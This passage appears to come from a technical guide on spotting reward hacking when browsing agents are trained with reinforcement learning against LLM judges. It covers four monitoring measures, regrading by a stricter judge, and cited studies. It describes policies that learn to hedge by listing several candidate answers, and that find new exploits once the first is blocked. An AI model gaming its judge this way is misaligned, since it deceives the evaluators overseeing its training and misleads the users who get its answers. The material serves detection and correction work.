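The average reward cannot reveal hedging that the judge accepts, so the developer needs other measures. Four are practical for browsing answers:

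| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per answer | A separate model lists the distinct entities in each answer | More answers name two or more |
| Answer length | A program counts the words in the answer field | Length rises steadily |
| Acceptance by answer type | The developer groups answers as single, hedged or vague and compares their rewards | Hedged or vague answers earn a growing share of the reward |
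| Disagreement with a stricter judge | A second judge regrades a sample of accepted answers | The second judge rejects a growing share |

The share of answers that name two or more candidates is more informative than the average number of candidates per answer, which a few long lists can distort. Length is the easiest to measure and revealed the problem in TikTok's query rewriter, but an alias adds length just as a second candidate does.

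Tracking the judge's acceptance rate for each type of answer can give an early warning. Suppose again that 5% of 256 responses are hedged, and that the judge accepts 20% of the hedged responses and 5% of the others. In each step, about 2.6 hedged responses and 12 others then earn reward. Hedged answers make up 5% of all responses but 17% of the rewarded ones.

A second judge is expensive, so developers use it only occasionally. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions, at 20 times the cost. In one medical run, both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

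Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may be stricter throughout. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. The scores of the lenient and strict judges compared earlier would diverge this way if the policy switched from committing to one answer to listing five candidates. The second judge must also pass the test for hedged answers, because if it were lenient on lists too, both scores would rise.

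*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured, every 25 steps, the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. For browsing, a stricter judge could regrade the answers to questions on which the policy has newly earned reward.

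Rejected answers also need checking, because the judge may be missing aliases. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) describes how its developers found gaps in their answer lists when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. If the judge repeatedly rejects the same name for a question during training, it is worth taking a minute to look up whether the name is a missing alias or a common mistake.

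### When a measure moves

A change in a measure is a reason to read answers before adjusting anything. The developer can compare 50 recently accepted answers with 50 from early in the run. Answers may be longer because they include harmless explanations, and they may name more candidates because a batch of questions asks for several things. If the stricter judge is rejecting valid aliases, the developer should add those names to its list.

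If hedged answers are earning reward, the developer should pause the run, correct the judge and repeat the test on the reserved questions. Adding judges may help less than expected. If three judges each accept 20% of hedged answers independently, a majority accepts about 10%, but judges that share a weakness will accept the same hedged answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026, not the paper by Thakur and colleagues) uses the spread between several judges' scores as part of the training signal, but the spread can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

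Correcting the judge may not be enough if the policy has already learned to hedge. If all eight attempts at a question are hedged, a strict judge scores them all 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The developer should then return to a saved version of the policy that still often commits to one answer. This discards the training done since then, including the searches. Based on the search cost that Chen and colleagues give for training on the live web, repeating a third of a run would cost about $1,500 in searches, plus compute.

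Changing the judge also makes new rewards impossible to compare directly with earlier ones or with those from other runs. A stricter judge lowers the average reward even if the policy is no worse. If answers are saved, both judges can grade the same sample to show how much their scores differ, without any new searching. The switch has to happen between training steps. If two judges graded different responses to one question, some would get a higher advantage only because their judge was more lenient.

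The new judge will also have weaknesses. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first kind of answer a policy had exploited, another kind took over only 10 or 20 steps later in training than the first had. A browsing policy no longer rewarded for "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl" might instead give a main answer with a fallback, or a vague description. The developer therefore has to rerun the whole test after changing the judge, not just the part that failed.

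A judge can change without the developer's knowledge, since companies sometimes update the models they host. Feng and colleagues recorded the system identifier returned with each DeepSeek response to check that the judge stayed the same throughout their main test. They also compared FactForm's scores under two different judge models and found that 4.4% of the answers accounted for 93% of the difference. The average over all answers could therefore stay almost the same even if the verdicts on one unusual kind of answer changed completely. Regrading the seven-answer test regularly would catch such a change if it affected hedged answers or aliases.
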